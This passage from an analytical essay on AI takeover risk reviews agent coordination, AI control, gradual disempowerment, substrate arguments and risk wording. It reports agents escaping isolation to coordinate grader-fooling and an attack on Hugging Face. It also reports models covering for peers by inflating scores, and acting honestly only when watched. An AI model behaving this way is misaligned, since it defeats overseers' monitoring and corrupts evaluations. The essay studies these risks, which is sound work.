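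OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cooperation extended across two models, both OpenAI's.

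The agents had a good reason to cooperate, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and a general way to fool the automated grader would have helped them all. But some agents also ran experiments that could help the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own task. Others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent passed its research on to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their instructions.

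The agents invented rules for staying out of each other's way, but sometimes came into conflict anyway. After problems with impersonation, they developed a way to sign messages. Cooperation also didn't protect them from losing their machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because some outside process had shut them down.

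A takeover that relied on large numbers of AI systems would require this ability to divide up work and recruit helpers, so the attack makes Karnofsky's assumption more plausible. But cheating on a test is a much easier aim to share than ruling the world, and most of these agents gave up little by helping. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of what happened. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, read most of the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

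Cotra, one of the three, drew a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Six months earlier, publicly known cases of cheating had involved single agents that tampered with their own tests. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company, where agents would secretly keep copies of themselves running, recruit newer models, and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research. She expected leading agents to be able to start such an operation within six months.

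The comparison depends on how one measures the distance. The agents went from working alone to working in groups of hundreds, a big change, but they hid their actions only from an automated grader. To take over, they would still have had to hide a longer plan from human investigators and then defeat governments. Cotra agrees that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, though she thinks they easily could have.

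### AIs from rival companies

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs having to coordinate, for instance across different companies. Rival AIs are trained differently, so one can't assume that another would decide as it does. One could also expose another's plans and earn more trust from its own developers.

AI systems would not need to share the same ultimate goal. Karnofsky thinks people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if they were far more capable than humans. Rival AIs might also make a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027 when they build a joint successor. But no court would enforce such a deal, so each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises.

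Some experiments suggest that models may help each other without making a deal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models from six companies. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model, but never told it to protect that model. All eight sometimes disobeyed the user to protect the other model. They protected uncooperative models too, but cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%.

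In some of these tests, the model graded the other model, which would be shut down if its score was too low. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores, and some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. The 99% is the highest rate, not a typical one, and a model in a staged test may be imitating familiar stories about loyalty. Protecting another AI from shutdown is also very different from helping it seize power.

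Other studies find that cooperation varies a good deal. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models in seven situations where they could help or harm other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate overall. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models of their own family better than others, which fits the idea that copies would cooperate more easily than rivals. The researchers can't tell whether the models acted out of concern for the others or for some other reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in ten cooperation games and finds differences between companies and between generations of models. An AI planning a takeover could therefore not assume that a rival, or even its own successor, would help.

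Karnofsky also thinks rival AIs could make people safer. He imagines that the leading companies take moderate precautions, companies further behind take fewer, and some developers take none. The leading companies' AIs would run most of the economy and could detect and obstruct dangerous AIs. He expects this to end well more often than not, because the side with 70 or 90% of the resources usually wins.

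Wiblin objected that the most reckless company might have the best AI because it spent less effort on safety, or might make a sudden leap that the others could not match. Karnofsky conceded that people would have a problem if the reckless companies were not behind. He also accepted that a small minority could do enormous damage if some weapon greatly favoured the attacker, but he considers such weapons historically rare.

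His expectation also depends on the guards doing their job. *Peer-Preservation* tests this better, in some ways, than it tests whether AIs would plot together, because several of its models were assigned to judge another AI and covered for it instead. An otherwise well-behaved AI may be a poor guard if it doesn't want other AIs shut down. Companies could look for guards without this tendency, but they would have to test for it.

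### Lessons from coups

People who seize a state face a similar coordination problem. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses research on coups to examine what AIs could and couldn't achieve by working together. It draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's work on coup attempts in Ghana, which showed that officers based their actions on which side they expected to win.

Suppose ten army units don't much care who rules but dread being on the losing side of a coup. Each will do what it expects the other nine to do, so the same units with the same weapons could all stay loyal or all join the plotters. A convincing sign that one side has already won can therefore decide the outcome.

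Suppose a unit gains $G$ by joining a coup that succeeds, loses $L$ by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. If $p$ is the probability of success, joining pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the unit should join only if it is more than 90% sure of success. The same calculation applies to an AI deciding whether to join others. An AI whose developers are about to replace it has little to lose, so it might accept much worse odds.

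Sahoo and Shenk also cite two recent coups as examples. In Turkey in 2016, the government kept channels it could use to dispute the plotters' claim to have won, and the coup failed. In Myanmar in 2021, the army used its control of communications to strengthen its hold on power, but it had first seized power through its ordinary chain of command.

Control of computers and networks would therefore not be enough for AIs to take over a state. Officials, commanders and operators would still decide whether to obey, and somebody would need the force to impose a new authority. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that AI systems could contribute to a coup, but that coordination among them would not by itself make an event a coup. This is partly true by definition, since a coup has to displace the government. But they are surely right that an AI would also have to win people's compliance, and coordinating with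 other AIs does not achieve that.

AIs might still strongly influence what people expect. If commanders learned about a crisis mainly from AI systems, those systems could make a contested situation look settled. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want officials to have independent sources of information. They also borrow an idea from rulers who divide their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. In a computer system, separate, simple components would hold the power to check what is running, withdraw permissions and restore control.

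All this assumes that armies consist of people. Autonomous weapons would follow whoever controlled their software, regardless of which side was winning. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that fear of falling behind might lead countries to give AI real military power sooner than they would like, and that this could allow an AI coup to succeed when it would otherwise fail.

### Losing control without an agreement

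AIs with no shared aim could still defeat human control if their separate actions combined to undermine it. Sahoo and Shenk call one form of this compute-sovereignty capture, in which a government loses an essential power over important computers, such as the power to stop a program, and has no independent way to regain it. The government may still have legal authority over the computers and even own them.

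In their example, five AI agents help run military computers, each with a narrow job. The government orders them to stop a dangerous program. At the start, no agent can restart the program alone, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But certain agents can restart it together, with each doing only what its own rules allow.

Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents. A particular pair can restart the program, and so can a group of three that shares one member with the pair. Eight groups contain the pair, since each of the other three agents may be in or out. Two more contain the group of three but not the whole pair, so ten of the 31 groups can restart the program.

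The agents in the example don't plan, learn or want to resist. The danger comes from approving each agent's permissions without considering what the others can do, not from the number of agents, since a single agent with all the same permissions could do everything the five can. The agent shared by the pair and the three is the only one that can restart programs, and it belongs to all ten dangerous groups. Removing its permission to restart programs would solve the problem, but would also prevent legitimate restarts.

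Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for an imaginary system. They ran no experiment and don't claim that any real system has the flaw. But the example makes it harder to argue that people are safe as long as AIs can't agree on a plan.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control of their civilisation without any AI resisting an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt to gain power.

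It begins with two reasons economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that they can't function without people. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers and customers, so they have to pay people and make things that people want.

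If AI does the work instead, most wages disappear, and without new forms of redistribution, people lose most of their spending power. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would no longer put pressure on employers, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, much as Binder observed of rulers who rely on oil revenue.

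Competition pushes companies to give AI more control. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions, even if the managers of both would prefer to keep people in charge. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, so employers depend on AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people are well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct 10%. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and the AIs' by 15%, after forty years people will spend more than three times as much as before, but only about 10% of the total. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think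 this could plausibly end in human extinction.

One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still take those decisions back. Democracies already tax and regulate powerful industries, and voters who were losing their incomes would have a strong motive to demand a share of the wealth.

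Kulveit and colleagues reply that the remedies would also weaken. People might use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Success would make them richer, and so more influential. AI could also give governments more power over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for people to organise. Those who adopted AI would tend to outcompete anyone who refused.

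These are good reasons to think reversal would become harder, but they don't show it would become impossible. Much depends on timing, since voters have most of their power early on, when the harm is least visible. Barnett likewise rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, which is weaker than calling it permanent.

Humanity as a whole also might not lose control if AIs faithfully obeyed their owners, because the owners would keep their influence even if most people lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work may become too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise, leaving the owners in charge only in name. Their argument still seems to require some failure of supervision, although it does not require an AI that wants to escape supervision.

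Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover. In gradual disempowerment, people passively lose control by handing over power. No AI seizes it, so this is not a takeover in the strict sense. Writers who care mainly about the outcome may think the distinction matters little, since people could end up with equally little say.

The distinction matters more for prevention, because an AI that planned a takeover would need secrecy, allies and a way to overcome resistance, and people could look for signs of all three. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI be cheaper than people and that competition reward those who use it. Testing AI systems for hostile motives might not reveal this danger, because the systems might have none. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and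 that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

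## Whether it matters what the agent is made of

The AI systems discussed so far run on computer chips. An agent could also run on living cells, or consist of a large group of people. An agent's substrate is the physical material and machinery it runs on. Some writers think the substrate does not affect what a takeover requires, while others think it makes some requirements easier to meet and some harder. A few think that self-sustaining machines would eventually kill everyone simply because of what they are made of.

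### The case that it makes no difference

Substrate independence is the idea that what a system can do depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. An abacus and a computer chip give the same answer to a sum, though the chip is faster. The five dimensions of an AI system introduced earlier (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) fit this idea because none of them is defined in terms of a material. If two agents matched on all five, we would learn nothing more about what one could do from knowing that it was made of silicon.

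Definitions of intelligence usually don't mention what an agent is made of. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It also uses a broader measure, optimisation power, which includes an agent's allies and resources and its ability to get more of them. A person, a program and a company can all have optimisation power.

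Consciousness isn't a requirement either. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI can select and carry out actions without having any experiences, and can do great harm without hostility. Whether AIs are conscious matters a good deal for how people should treat them, but hardly at all for whether they could take over. (People who believed that an AI was conscious might be more willing to help it, but this would be so even if they were wrong.)

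An AI does not need a body of its own either. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as only one way an AI can act, and software as another. Toolformer, an early system they give as an example, is a language model that learned when to use a calculator, a translator or a calendar.

An AI without a body still needs some channel to the physical world, and people can often narrow the channels it has. An AI with read-only access to a database, for instance, cannot alter the records directly, though it might mislead somebody who can. The argument shows that the requirements are the same for every agent, not that every agent is equally able to meet them. A swimmer and a pilot who must cross the Atlantic by tomorrow face the same requirement, but only the pilot can meet it.

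### What digital hardware gives an agent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, in a passage that also appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Several concern speed and size. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while computers can exchange signals at the speed of light. If every part of a mind had to be able to signal any other part and get an answer within ten milliseconds, a biological brain could be at most about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could in principle be as large as a dwarf planet.

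Sotala points out that even a small speed advantage adds up. A mind that thinks 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thought each year. Adding chips doesn't always make a mind faster, because some steps of a task must happen in sequence, but it might let the mind consider more things at once.

The ability to be copied is probably a digital mind's largest advantage. When Sotala wrote, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might need further training before doing skilled work. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy a digital mind quickly, and the copy starts with everything the original knew.

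Digital minds could also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that synchronise their memories every hour, so that each one knows whatever any of them has discovered. Today's AI falls well short of this. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that what a language model learns during a conversation does not change its weights, though other software may store it. Copies can exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but each copy then has to find and interpret the right message.

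Editing is harder to assess. A digital mind could make thousands of slightly different copies of itself, test them all and keep the best. To show how much software improvements can matter, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

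But Sotala says that most of the advantages he lists depend on minds being easy to modify. Developers can change any number inside a current model but often can't predict the effect. An AI that edited itself would have the same problem unless it understood itself much better than its developers do. It might even edit itself so that it seemed to be achieving its goals when it wasn't, a failure known as wireheading.

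While people control the computers an AI runs on, they can also use copying and editing against it, for example by testing copies of it or restoring an earlier version. Being easy to copy and edit therefore helps an AI much more once it controls its own hardware.

### What digital hardware costs

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes possible digital geniuses that never need to sleep or eat. They would still need chips, cooled buildings, uninterrupted electricity and a long supply chain to replace worn-out equipment. People, by contrast, can go without food for days, heal from small injuries and reproduce without factories.

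Remmelt Ellen believes that machines could eventually displace all life, but he acknowledges in *The Control Problem* (2023) that brains process information far more efficiently than current chips do, and that artificial life takes more to get started than biological life. Humans are now doing that initial work by building the factories and power stations. He thinks that once this industry exists, machines could spread much faster than living things.

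Large data centres are hard to hide and impossible to move quickly. Copies of one model may also share the same weakness, so a single flaw or countermeasure could affect all of them. Human rebels are slower and less united, but they are unlikely to all fail at once.

Digital hardware makes it easier for an agent to grow but harder for it to survive the early stages, when people own everything it needs.

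### Substrate-needs convergence

The strongest claim about substrate comes from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design. His argument, which he calls substrate-needs convergence, concerns machinery that learns and no longer needs people to operate it, maintain it or make its parts. Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry and has tried to make it easier to follow, reserves the term "general AI" for such machinery. The argument has five steps.

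1. Every physical part wears out. Machinery that has to last without people must make its own replacements, so it must also run the necessary mines, chemical plants and factories.
2. The parts keep changing. The machinery learns new code, installs new hardware and connects existing parts in new ways.
3. Some of these changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts to last or multiply. Those parts become more common, even if nothing in the system planned it.
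4. The conditions that help machines differ from the conditions that living things need.
5. No control system can detect and correct all these effects, so the environment gradually becomes better for machines and eventually deadly for people.

In the third step, the parts that spread are the ones that remain, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug without intending to. This differs from instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks resources because they help it reach a goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls Darwinian selection "perfectly substrate-neutral", since it works on software as well as on living things. So Landry and Ellen's argument relies on a kind of substrate independence until the fourth step, where the material begins to matter.

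Ellen illustrates the fourth step with temperature. Making chips involves melting silicon at more than 1,400°C, and chips compute best when very cold, but people need something close to room temperature all their lives. A factory can keep its heat inside, and Ellen agrees that temperature is easy to measure and control locally, but says the real danger comes from countless other conditions that no control system would track.

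For the fifth step, he describes control as a loop in which the machinery has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with what people need, and act to correct any difference. Any stage can fail. If each one dealt correctly with 99% of the effects that reached it, a number chosen only for illustration, the whole loop would deal correctly with about 95%. Correction could also make the remaining problem harder, because removing the harmful changes it can detect leaves more room for the ones it can't.

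The strongest form of the conclusion is that the probability of human extinction approaches certainty over the long term, and that nothing could prevent this. This is supposed to hold even if the machinery starts with exactly the goals people wanted. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it. Landry estimates that the process would destroy ecosystems worldwide in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons to expect it to be fast, such as how quickly machines can copy code and make new hardware, but gives no calculation.

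If Landry and Ellen are right, an AI could cause extinction without wanting power or overcoming any resistance. That would be a passive loss of control, not a takeover. It would also begin only after machines could keep themselves going without people, which Lee thinks could take fifty years or more. We can therefore learn very little from the theory about what an AI would need to take over before then.

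The theory's proponents also accept that whether it applies depends partly on what the agent is made of. Petillo summarized the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) and asked, in the discussion below it, whether the theory would apply to creatures that technology companies had bioengineered to do the work of advanced AI. The answer was that it would not, or only to a limited extent. Such creatures might still be dangerous in other ways, and the original problem would return if they moved their minds onto networked machines.

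### Has anyone shown that control is impossible?

Petillo divides the theory into nine steps and aims to show that it is plausible, without taking a position on whether it is true. Most of the disagreement is about his fifth step, that preserving an AI's original goals always requires more control than is available to any system. He compares two physical systems to explain why this might be so. In a gas, the random movements of the molecules average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow until predictions of their movement are useless. If an AI's effects on the world are as hard to predict as the movement of the three bodies, more intelligence may not be enough to control those effects.

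One commenter objected that people already run very complicated systems with very few failures. They leave a margin for error and build in backups so that small mistakes cancel out instead of accumulating, and a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. A defender of the theory cited Boeing, which had extensive safety procedures and still made an aircraft that lost a door in flight. This shows that mistakes get past good controls. But occasional accidents are far from enough to support the theory, which is that harmful effects will keep accumulating until nobody can survive them.

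Control doesn't have to be complete to prevent that. Suppose that a part with some harmful change would, if nothing interfered, produce $r$ working copies of itself before wearing out, and that the control system removes a fraction $d$ of those copies. The change spreads only if

$$r(1-d) > 1$$

If $r$ is 2, removing slightly more than half of the copies is enough to make the change die out. If $r$ is 10, the system has to remove more than 90%. So control can still succeed even though it is always incomplete.

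Some changes may well escape detection altogether, as Ellen could reply, so that $d$ is zero for them. But they would have to stay undetected, or become impossible to reverse, while they spread widely enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that cared about people could monitor the air, the water and people's health directly, without tracing every cause. The theory has to settle whether such an AI would notice in time and still be able to act.

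A capable AI could also limit its own drift by reducing the variation that selection works on, for example by copying its code exactly. Ellen himself stresses that standard hardware lets different machines run identical code in the same way, and the theory's defenders accept that computers can correct errors in individual bits very reliably. But they doubt that the same methods would work for a whole automated economy that keeps learning new code and rebuilding its factories. A cautious AI might therefore have to learn and change more slowly than it could. It might then lose out to less cautious rivals, but competition between AIs is a different problem from the impossibility of control.

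Others question the fourth step. A commenter on Ellen's essay suggested that machines could do their most harmful work elsewhere in the solar system. Very different kinds of organism have also sometimes evolved to live together. Petillo replies that selection acts on every part of the machinery all the time, so sceptics need to explain why the machines would leave any place alone indefinitely. That challenge is reasonable, but the burden of proof is on those who claim something is impossible.

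Another commenter argued that an AI that really cared about people would understand the theory and switch itself off. Petillo thinks this might work while the AI is still in a laboratory, but that once it has spread around the world, shutting down might favor whichever parts are hardest to stop.

The theory's supporters admit that they have no mathematical proof. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, an invitation to join a project led by Ellen, says that Landry has formalised his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, but that other researchers can't readily check it. The project aimed to express part of this reasoning as a theorem, using a simplified model that Landry had worked out in conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. In Sandberg's description, mathematical functions represent the AI and the system that tries to control it, and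 these functions differ in complexity and in how thoroughly they mix up information ("hashiness"). If the project succeeded, it would show only that nobody could guarantee safety. Showing that extinction must eventually follow was to be a later step.

Published results on the limits of control are too weak to support the theory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure for certifying highly expressive AI systems as safe can be infallible, complete and fast enough to be practical all at once. For programs in general, no method can always confirm that a violation will never happen. For a fixed, finite system, the answer can always be worked out, but doing so may take far too long. Engineers might still prove that a particular system is safe, especially if they designed it to be easy to check. A system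 can also be safe even if no one can prove it.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation from human input and remain as safe as it was at the start. This gives some support to the worry about drift, that machines left to themselves would change for the worse. But the paper is about what agents learn from one another, not their physical needs, and people could avoid the problem by continuing to correct the agents. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that complete control of general AI is impossible in principle but limited alignment is achievable.

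Landry and Ellen are right that a plan to give an AI good goals is incomplete unless it also makes those goals last. They have not shown that making them last is impossible.

### Four agents compared

The five dimensions let us compare a digital AI with three other agents. The first is an emulated brain, or upload, which would be a software copy of a particular human mind. The second is an engineered biological agent, which here means a hypothetical living creature with a specially designed brain, not a disease. The third is a large human organisation, such as a multinational company or an army. Only digital AIs and organisations exist today, so the two middle columns are informed guesses.

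| | Digital AI | Emulated brain | Engineered biological agent | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could far exceed people and improve quickly | One person's skills, perhaps at higher speed | Limited by brain size and slow nerve signals | Many specialists, none thinking faster than a person |
| Autonomy | What its operators allow, or what it can take | The same, unless the law treats it as a person | Can act by itself unless confined | Wide legal freedom, but its members have to cooperate |
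| Access | Networks directly, physical things through people or machines | The same | Its own body, and any tools it can get | Staff, money and property from the start |
| Persistence | Copies and backups, while power and chips last | The same | Food, healing and offspring, but no backups | Replaces members who leave, while it can attract new ones |
| Strategic competence | Little evidence over long campaigns | Human experience of dealing with people | Depends on its design and upbringing | Long experience, but factions may pull it in different directions |

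The requirements for taking over don't depend on what an agent is made of. All four need a way to affect the physical world, a supply of energy and materials, and the ability to adapt when others resist. To take over, each would also have to make people obey it or manage without them, and keep its position permanently.

The main difficulty depends on what the agent is made of. A digital AI can multiply quickly, but it starts on somebody else's machines. An emulated brain has the same problem and may also need much more computing power. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate that emulating a brain at normal speed would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. The hardware for Karnofsky's 300 million AIs could run about 30,000 emulations at the lower figure, but not even one at the higher. Copies of a person might cooperate no better than people do now, though some might accept deletion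 as long as other copies survived. According to Bostrom, the first emulations would not be able to swap memories easily.

The biological agent wouldn't need chips or a data centre, and it could feed itself. But it couldn't make copies of an adult, so a population would take years to grow, and each new creature would have to learn almost everything again. It would also need air, water and temperatures much like the ones we need. That would give it a reason to keep the Earth habitable that a self-sufficient machine might lack, although it could still compete with people for land and food.

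An organisation can already own property, sign contracts and give orders that people obey, while the other kinds of agent would have to acquire these powers. The researcher James Bach has argued that organisations are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them stronger without changing their nature. Sotala disagrees, because an organisation can work on more things at once by hiring more people, but it can't make them think faster or copy its best employee. It also tends to become less efficient as it grows, and a small group inside it may use it for their own ends. No organisation has gained lasting control of the whole world, even though some empires had enormous resources. This suggests that resources and authority are not enough against opponents of similar ability, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that could outthink them.

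An AI working inside a large organisation could combine its own speed and ability to copy itself with the organisation's money, legal standing and staff. In the extreme case, Ellen would count a company itself as a general AI if it automated everything, including the production of its own parts.

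## Whether the risk should be described openly as catastrophe

Most people who warn about an AI takeover assume that it would be a disaster, and few argue for this. Carlsmith, however, made it a separate premise and gave it a 95% chance, while the superforecasters gave it only 40%. Defining "takeover" as a kind of catastrophe hides this disagreement without settling it. How to speak to the public is a separate question, because someone can be sure that a takeover would be catastrophic and still doubt that "everyone dies" belongs on the cover of a book.

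### From AI power to human disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This definition leaves open whether the disempowerment would be bad. Bales mostly sets that question aside, though he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from citizens losing democratic control.

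He examines whether humans would lose power if AIs gained an enormous amount of it, which other writers often assume without argument. "Power" has two meanings. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and anyone subject to it illegitimately has lost power. Power-to is the ability to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and influential, but the patients can also do more than they could before.

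Instrumental convergence concerns power-to, meaning the ability to achieve goals. Money and technology help an AI reach almost any goal, whether or not it controls anybody. So anyone who argues that humans will lose power simply because AIs gain it has switched from this meaning of "power" to power over others.

To repair the argument, one has to say what people would lose. Bales separates three things:

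- **Domination:** AIs hold illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

One can happen without the others. Imagine that people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody takes orders from a machine, but humanity has a say in very little of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from whether the outcome would be bad.

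One way to complete the argument is to show that AIs would want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works only if the AIs are in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Force would also have to serve the AIs better than trade. War is risky even for the likely winner, and people under attack could use whatever AI systems they still controlled.

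Bales allows that any AI able to overpower people might already have no use for them. But if physical work is as hard to automate as Lee expects, such an AI might still need workers.

People would also lose power if AIs took the land, energy and materials they live on, even if the AIs neither needed nor feared people. How much the AIs took would depend on the scope of their goals. A system that only has to give advice about one share trade within the next minute needs very little, whereas one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more.

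Bales finishes with ten claims that bear on the conclusion, though not all of them have to be true. Four concern AIs' goals, three their ability to gain power, and three the circumstances, such as whether the Goldilocks zone exists. He thinks the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

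### What a definition can conceal

If someone defines a takeover as a catastrophe in which AIs seize power and humans lose it, evidence that AIs can earn money or break into computers looks like evidence for all three claims, although it bears only on whether AIs could seize power. People can then avoid explaining why humans would lose power, or why that would be so bad.

The superforecasters' first five answers multiply to about 0.5%, their implied probability of permanent disempowerment. Their sixth answer, on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, reduces the product to about 0.2%. Defining disempowerment as catastrophic would therefore more than double their implied probability of catastrophe without any new information about AI.

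The sixth step also has an argument in its favor. Bales suggests that AIs with moral status might have a fair claim to most of the influence in a society where they outnumbered people. He adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society.

Leaving the bad outcome out of the definition causes the opposite problem. If "takeover" only means that AIs hold most of the power, the word covers both a future in which people thrive and one in which they are all dead. A reader could accept that a takeover is likely without realising that it might be fatal. One reason it might be, according to Bales, is that people who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions, and disenfranchising them would remove that safeguard.

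A definition in between seems best. It should include the permanent loss of human control over civilisation, but leave open how many people would die and how bad the result would be overall.

Even so, Cotra finds that "what counts as 'takeover' is confusing", which is partly why she prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI.

In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements implicit, compared with 9% of their factual claims. But a shared definition would not end the dispute, because the optimists and pessimists about existential risk in those interviews differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

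### The words people have used

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The statement gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both sign it.

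Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term to mean that people lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses it.

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. The title presents everyone's death as certain, but only if someone builds superintelligence, and it gives no date.

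In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Days later his colleague Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, said publicly that there was more than a one in ten chance of AI killing every human within ten years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how the estimate spread worldwide.

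| Wording | What would happen | How likely | Condition or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Human extinction | Not stated | None |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, change or stop a model | Not stated | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's title, 2025 | Everyone dies | Certain | If anyone builds superintelligence |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Over 10% | Within ten years |

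"Loss of control" is by far the broadest of these. It covers both the permanent overthrow of human government and the week in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did no lasting harm to humanity, so a listener can't tell which the speaker is worried about. Hubinger's wording is the most informative because it includes the outcome, the period and the odds, which lets other people say whether their own estimate is higher or lower.

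### The case for saying it outright

The simplest argument for describing the risk openly is honesty. A researcher who believes that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but speaks only of "societal-scale risks", misleads listeners about that belief. It is also dishonest to overstate the risk. Someone who expects people to survive a takeover and live under the rule of machines should not say that everyone will die.

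In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe. In his view, listeners react better to someone who treats the concern as sensible than to someone who seems ashamed of it.

In January 2026, Cotra complained that definitions of artificial general intelligence use "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks", which make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people. Much the same is true of "loss of control" in warnings about risk. Her remedy was to describe the consequences in detail. Most people can picture machines that would keep running after every human had died, however likely they think that is. Such a description can be vivid without being exaggerated, and a listener can disagree with a particular part of it.

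Clear warnings may also be useful later. Wiblin writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. A minister could more easily claim to have misunderstood a warning about "loss of control" than one about extinction.

### Overclaiming and lost credibility

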